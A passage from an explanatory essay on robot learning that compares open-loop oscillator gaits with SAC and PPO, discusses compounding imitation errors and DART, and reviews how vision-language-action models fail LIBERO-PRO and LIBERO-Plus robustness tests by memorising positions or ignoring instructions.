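Here q_i(t) is the desired angle of joint i at time t. The amplitude a_i sets how far the joint swings, b_i sets the middle of the swing, and φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at the rate ω_swing while the sine is positive and at ω_stance otherwise, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All the joints share these two rates.

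The formula doesn't depend on what happens to the robot, so Raffin and colleagues could compute the whole sequence in advance. An evolution strategy chooses about a dozen parameters for each robot body. The networks trained with PPO had 800 times as many on average, and those trained with SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm, had 27,000 times as many.

The robot isn't entirely without sensors, however. A standard controller at each joint turns the desired angle into a torque:

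torque = k_p · (desired angle − actual angle) − k_d · (actual joint speed)

where k_p and k_d are fixed constants. This keeps the joint close to its schedule, and it needs to measure the joint to do so. Raffin and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, because real robots usually come with such a controller. The policy itself receives no information about balance, speed or contact with the ground.

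The table shows average scores over ten training runs. SAC, PPO and the first set of oscillators each had one million steps of practice.

| Simulated body | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
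| Swimmer (no legs) | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

SAC did far better than the other methods on every robot except Swimmer, where the oscillators did best. With equal training, the oscillators also beat PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah. The PPO results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them is probably a mistake.

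The oscillators look better than they are for two reasons. First, a million steps is a short training run for PPO, which reached 2,964 on Ant in Nie and colleagues' experiments, although their set-up may have differed in other ways. Second, the standard rewards for Ant, Hopper and Walker2d include a point for each step the body stays up, to a maximum of 1,000 per episode, so much of the oscillators' 1,235 on Ant may come from not falling over. The scores after three times as much training are harder to dismiss, because a body can't earn 2,000 points just by staying upright.

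### Noisy sensors and real motors

Raffin and colleagues next disturbed the trained policies by adding random errors to one sensor reading, or by replacing that reading with zero or a large constant. SAC's performance dropped rapidly. PPO's performance also dropped, but less. The oscillators were unaffected because they never used the reading.

The learned policies didn't need that sensor either, although the original SAC policy had become sensitive to it. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the sensor, it learned to disregard the reading and coped much better with the noise. Feedback lets a policy correct errors in its movement, but it also allows sensor errors to disturb that movement.

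Pushes had the opposite effect on the comparison, lowering the oscillators' scores. At each step, there was a 5% chance of a 5-newton push in a random direction, which came to about 50 pushes per episode. Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that an open-loop controller can't recover from a fall.

They also tried both methods on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and its legs. The task was to travel as far as possible in five seconds. They trained the policies in a simulator without randomisation, then ran each one ten times on the robot.

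| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

On the robot, the oscillators kept 65% of their speed and produced the fastest walk recorded for it, while SAC kept 5%. SAC's policy had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which caused jerky movements that could damage the motors.

The simulator modelled the springs but not the motors' own dynamics, which probably made gaits built from rapidly reversing commands look better than they were. If a real motor behaved like a simple filter with a response time of about 50 milliseconds, it would reproduce 85% of a smooth swing that repeats twice a second, the fastest rate the oscillators could use on this robot. At the 60 commands per second used here, a command that reverses at every step repeats 30 times a second, and the motor would reproduce only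 11% of it.

This experiment shows that a policy can use feedback and still depend on its simulator, and that a fixed plan can transfer better. It isn't evidence that reinforcement learning needs oscillators to work on real robots, because SAC was trained without randomisation or a reward for smooth movement, both of which developers of walking robots commonly use.

### How a gait can absorb a push

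The inverted pendulum makes it seem that any error in walking must grow until something corrects it. But the body and the ground can do the correcting. Suppose that each stride of a robot adds a fixed speed J, and that each landing of the feet removes a fraction k of its current speed. Its speed after the next stride is then

v(n + 1) = (1 − k) · v(n) + J.

With k = 0.4 and J = 0.4 m/s, the robot settles at 1 m/s. If a push from behind raises its speed to 1.5 m/s, the speeds after the next five strides are 1.30, 1.18, 1.11, 1.06 and 1.04. The faster the robot moves, the more speed it loses at each landing, so it returns towards 1 m/s without the controller measuring anything or changing its plan.

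Near a limit cycle, each stride generally multiplies a small error by some factor λ, which is 0.6 in the example. The table compares this with an error that neither grows nor shrinks, and with the factor of 5.2 for an uncorrected lean. The last column assumes that every stride also adds a new small random error of typical size s.

| Factor per stride (λ) | One error after five strides | Typical total error after 100 strides |
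|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% of its original size | 1.25s |
| 1 | unchanged | 10s |
| 5.2 | about 3,800 times its original size | the robot has fallen |

An open-loop gait can continue indefinitely under small disturbances if λ is below 1 for every kind of error that matters. A wide stance helps a robot recover from tilting. If its centre of mass is 15 cm high and its feet are 10 cm to either side, it drops back onto its feet after a sideways tilt of less than 34 degrees, but tips over if it tilts further. A strong enough push will therefore topple a robot using any such gait. In the relay between walking policies, Ant rarely failed after a change of controller, which may have been due more to its four legs than to its policies.

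This explanation of the results is likely, but Raffin and colleagues did not demonstrate it, because they did not measure how quickly their robots' errors shrank. They do suggest that the oscillators may be using the robots' natural dynamics, such as the way a springy leg tends to bounce, because one pair of rates was enough for all the joints of each body.

Some errors have a λ of 1, so they don't fade by themselves. A robot that loses 10 cm to a push stays 10 cm behind, because the oscillators get no sensor input. On flat ground this is harmless because the same step works everywhere, an advantage that JERK's blind runs in Sonic also had. On stairs, the next foot would come down on an edge. Heading errors don't fade either. If a push turns the robot by 60 degrees, it will keep walking steadily, but only half of its movement will be in the intended direction.

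For these reasons, Raffin and colleagues recommend using a simple rhythm to produce the gait and feedback to recover from falls, adapt to changing conditions and follow a goal.

Oscillators also make noise harder to use as a test. If an oscillator completes one cycle per second and the controller sends 60 commands per second, repeating the previous command puts the desired joint angle off by at most about a tenth of its amplitude. A stable gait would therefore probably pass a test with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous command, even if it used no information about its surroundings. Blocking or scrambling the policy's inputs tests more directly whether it uses them.

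## Robot arms that repeat trained movements

Blocking or scrambling a policy's inputs is also a useful test for robot arms. Many arms now run on *vision-language-action (VLA) models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network that relates pictures to text, train it on large collections of robot recordings, then fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of the tasks it will do (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*).

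VLA models mostly learn by imitation. For each moment in a recording, training adjusts the model to output the action the demonstrator took. The model can learn movements that suit only the arrangement of objects in the recordings, even though it has no score to maximise and so can't discover exploits by searching for a higher one. Some arms that succeed in over 90% of standard tests reach for an object's old position after a tester has moved it.

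### How copying errors compound

A skilled demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) mentions an early self-driving car that steered towards the edge of the road and couldn't get back.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. Suppose an episode has H steps, and the policy errs at each step with probability ε. After its first error it is lost, and it forfeits one point for that step and every later one. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1 points, so the expected loss is

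Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1) ≤ min(H, εH²), summing over t from 1 to H.

The square appears because a longer episode has more steps where the first error can happen and more points left to lose after it. The table uses an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps | Points lost if the policy never recovers | Points lost if it recovers by the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

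*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that such worst-case losses are unavoidable in some tasks, even if an expert tells the learner what to do in the states it reaches. In many real tasks, though, a slightly wrong movement leaves the arm close to states it was trained on.

Adding noise during demonstrations can teach a policy to recover from errors. In DART, the software adds random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands, and the demonstrator has to correct for them. Training pairs each state with the action the demonstrator intended, so the policy learns the corrections without copying the disturbances.

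The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make, but nobody knows those errors until the policy exists. DART therefore alternates between collecting demonstrations and training. After each round, it compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the same states and sets the covariance of the noise to

Σ = average of (a_policy − a_demonstrator)(a_policy − a_demonstrator)ᵀ.

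It then scales the noise to the final policy's expected total error. The covariance shows which parts of an action tend to be wrong together, so the noise pushes the robot in the directions the policy is likely to stray.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on a Toyota robot that had to push clutter aside to grasp an object. With four people giving the demonstrations, DART performed 62% better on average than ordinary imitation. The researchers expect no benefit if a policy can copy the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data, and they note that the noise DART adds may make people demonstrate worse.

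DART mainly teaches a robot to return to the demonstrated path after a slip. If someone moves the object, that path still leads to the object's old position.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO, published in 2023, is the most widely used benchmark for VLA models. In it, a simulated arm does household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It provides 50 human demonstrations of each task. Developers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

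LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as too small to see. A LIBERO score, like an Atari score with short no-op starts, therefore shows that a policy tolerates slight variation at the start, but not that it can handle a different arrangement of objects.

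LIBERO-PRO, released in October 2025, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all had success rates above 90% on LIBERO. When the objects' positions were changed, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. The best result was π0.5's 38% on the Goal suite.

They also describe how the arm failed. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing altogether, it closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", it made nearly the same movement as before and reached for the salad dressing.

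A further test moved the target object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 "units", and π0.5 beyond about 0.4, but Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm. The two limits are therefore 14 cm and 28 cm, which is a long way to move a soup can. They then measured π0.5 again on the Object suite:

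| Distance moved | Success, first direction | Success, second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

The zero scores at 35 cm are partly due to the benchmark. No policy could succeed in half of those episodes, mostly because the object was out of reach or the basket had been placed off the table. But π0.5 also failed in all the other episodes.

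More surprisingly, π0.5 succeeded in over 90% of episodes at 7 cm. A gripper that closed exactly where it had in training would probably miss a can or bottle that had moved by its own width, so π0.5 must have used its cameras to correct the movement rather than replaying a fixed sequence.

### Seven kinds of disturbance

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of disturbance. The table gives success rates for three of the models and the average drop across all ten.

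| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | Average drop, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | – |
| Different camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 62 points |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 60 points |
| Blur and other image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 40 points |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 30 points |
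| Different lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 30 points |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 25 points |
| Different background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 23 points |

Of these changes, altering the arm's starting pose is the most like a slip in a video game. The objects and the instruction stay the same, and the arm only has to move from an unusual position to a familiar one. Even so, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. Fei and colleagues changed the joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, which is about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians. One mistimed command would move the arm much less than that, so the test measures competence in unfamiliar states as well as the ability to correct small errors.

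Some episodes with layout changes added distracting objects, and others moved the target. Several models performed well despite the distractions, but success dropped considerably when the target moved.

### When a steady score means an ignored input

OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 16 points when the instruction was reworded. This could be because the model handles many phrasings correctly or because the instruction has little effect on its actions.

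Fei and colleagues therefore gave the model no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and dropped substantially only on the Long suite. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Rewording the instructions had little effect largely because the model ignored them, just as sensor noise had little effect on the walking oscillators because they never used the sensor.

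*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training encourages this. A demonstration contains many camera frames but only one instruction, so the images vary far more than the language. If the model can tell the task from the scene, reading the instruction barely improves its predictions. The players in the coloured maze stopped remembering the signal for a similar reason.

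A tester can check whether a model ignores language by paraphrasing an instruction, which shouldn't change what the arm does, and then requesting a different object, which should. A model that ignores language does the same thing in both cases, so it passes only the first test.

In the LIBERO-PRO results that Singh and Kanjilal reproduce, OpenVLA averaged 0.95 on tests that changed only the objects' appearance or the wording, which a robot can pass by repeating its trained movement. It solved none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. Averaging both kinds of test into a total score of 0.52 hides this failure.

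A score can also stay the same because the disturbance never reached the model. LIBERO's usual software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, and LIBERO-PRO leaves that name unchanged. A model may therefore receive the original wording in the rewording test. In the changed-task test, it may receive the old request while the software checks for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5's success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the new instruction. Singh and Kanjilal didn't check those figures, which come from an online issue thread, but the figures are a good reason to distrust near-zero scores on that test.

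Scores stay steady under different lighting because the models also use a second camera on the robot's wrist, and lighting affects its close-up view less. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero, which shows that these models do use what they see.

### Is it memorisation?

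The tests by Zhou and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that the models rely on rote memorisation of action sequences. Moving an object changes where the arm should go for the whole episode, so a policy could correct every small slip and still go to the wrong place, as the networks with memorised mazes did. Randomly disturbing the arm's commands during an episode would test more directly whether the policy depends on an exact sequence, but neither benchmark does this.

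In two of the more striking examples, the model also could not have learned a correct response. The demonstrations always included the object and a meaningful instruction, so none showed the arm stopping when either was missing. Asking for a different object that is on the table is a fairer test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used that test to find out what was directing the arm. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted it as a *reach* if it closed on the requested object. In their first test, they swapped the requested object with another one. Five of six models went almost exclusively to its old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

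Two kinds of shortcut could explain this result. The arm may be using a *scene shortcut*, where the familiar scene triggers the movement that went with it in training, or an *instruction shortcut*, where the name of an object triggers a movement to the place where that object used to stand. Both shortcuts take the arm to the same spot when the instruction is unchanged.

The second test kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. A model using a scene shortcut should move the arm to the original target, while one using an instruction shortcut should move it to where the newly requested object stood in its own training scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA moved the arm to the original target. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved it to the requested object's training position instead of to the object in view.

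π0.5 was a puzzle because it seemed to know where the object was. Inside these networks, *attention* weights determine how much each piece of the input draws on the others. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention didn't follow the bottle.

The instruction can affect π0.5's actions by two routes. It can combine with the image first, which lets the network locate the named object, or it can go directly to the part that generates movements. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted reaches to moved objects in 200 episodes. They counted more strictly in this test, so the unaltered model had 29 reaches instead of 42.

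| Change to π0.5 | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The route through the image was therefore already guiding some of the arm's movements, while the direct route pulled the arm back towards the object's old position. With objects in their usual positions, π0.5 still made 199 of 200 reaches after the direct route was blocked. An ordinary LIBERO test doesn't reveal the conflict because both routes lead to the same spot. π0 made no reaches to moved objects when either route was blocked, so its failure looked the same but had a different cause.

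Success also depended on distance. In another test, the researchers moved three objects from the Goal suite and left their old places empty.

| Reaches to the moved object | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

In the π models, the instruction probably sends the arm to a familiar area, and the camera images then help it adjust to what is there. π0.5 uses new camera images after every five actions, so it can make many small corrections. It has probably memorised a place rather than a trajectory. OpenVLA-OFT rarely reached even nearby objects, so it may still have memorised a movement.

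The researchers could also improve π0.5 without retraining it. The model builds each movement by repeatedly adjusting a random draft, and v is the adjustment it proposes. They replaced v with

v + 5(v − v_image) − (v − v_direct),

where v_image is the proposal with the main camera's route from object names to actions blocked, and v_direct is the proposal with the direct route blocked. The formula strengthens the effect of locating the object and removes the effect of the direct route. When objects in the Object suite swapped places, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 using some starting states that also appear in the test, so the gain may be slightly inflated. It still shows that π0.5 had skills that its low score concealed. The method didn't help with every object, however. Reaches for the barbecue sauce didn't improve, and the model's attention showed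 little preference for the sauce when given its name.

### Randomising positions in training

The next table compares several models on the two benchmarks in 2026. The first four rows come from Zhang, Li and colleagues, who left out LIBERO-PRO's Long suite. The RageVLA row is the average of Singh and Kanjilal's own results on the same three LIBERO-PRO suites.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | LIBERO-PRO, task changed | LIBERO-Plus, layout |
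|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 72.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% | 85.8% |
| π0.5 with the adjusted formula | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% | 82.5% |
| RageVLA | 96% | 61% | 56% | – |

Models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus's layout test than on LIBERO-PRO's test with moved objects. Some episodes in the LIBERO-Plus test only add distracting objects. The LIBERO-PRO test swaps objects' positions, so an arm that goes to an object's old position reaches a different object.

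RageVLA comes from a company, ragento.ai, and has 0.21 billion parameters compared with π0.5's 3.3 billion. Its developers applied domain randomisation to the layout of the table, placing objects and furniture at random positions and angles. They made new demonstrations by cutting the human ones into parts, such as approaching and grasping, and moving each part along with its object:

new gripper pose = (new object pose) · (old object pose)⁻¹ · (old gripper pose).

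If a bottle moves 20 cm to the left, so does the grasping movement, and if the bottle turns, the movement turns with it. The developers ran every new demonstration in the simulator and kept the 132,610 that completed the task as training data.

A separate part of the system finds the objects in the camera image and gives the policy a list of their positions. To check whether the policy used this list, they also assigned each object's position to another object in it, while leaving the camera images correct. Success on the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though the objects were in their usual places and a replayed movement should have worked. The policy was evidently acting on the listed positions.

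The policy still succeeded 96.5% of the time without the list, because it could rely on its other inputs. When a model scores about as well without an input, it may have ignored that input before or may now be using a substitute. Giving the model false information distinguishes these cases better than removing the input.

RageVLA averaged 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO across all the suites and types of change, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier model in the comparison. With objects moved 28 cm, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes in one direction and 49.5% in the other, while π0.5 succeeded in 10.5% and 7%. π0.5 had learned from the original demonstrations, and Singh and Kanjilal report only one training run. They also didn't test the new data and the list of positions separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from randomising positions.

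They stress that they took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO and never deliberately swapped two objects. But random placement can produce a swapped layout, so the test falls within the training range, much like a test on held-out game levels from the same generator. The result is good evidence that the policy can handle new positions on these tables, but not that it can handle other kinds of change.

RageVLA's developers randomised positions but did not vary the objects' appearance. On the Long suite, RageVLA succeeded in 45% of episodes with altered objects, compared with 92% for π0.5, so randomising positions had not made it robust to new colours and textures.

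Fei and colleagues also found uneven gains when they trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied demonstrations produced with their benchmark's tools. The model's total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a different camera view, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose.

Training with varied object positions does not remove a controller's other habits, even on a real robot. Tsagkas and colleagues trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, with both objects in varying positions. It did both almost perfectly, but when they instructed it to rotate the banana, it failed to apply the skill it had learned on the carrot.

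A stronger test of general robustness would leave one kind of disturbance out of training, use it only for testing, and repeat this for each kind. Combinations also need testing, because Fei and colleagues found that when they applied disturbances to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, success tended to fall below what independent effects would predict. If one disturbance alone leaves 80% of a model's success and another leaves 70%, independent effects would leave 56% when the two are combined.
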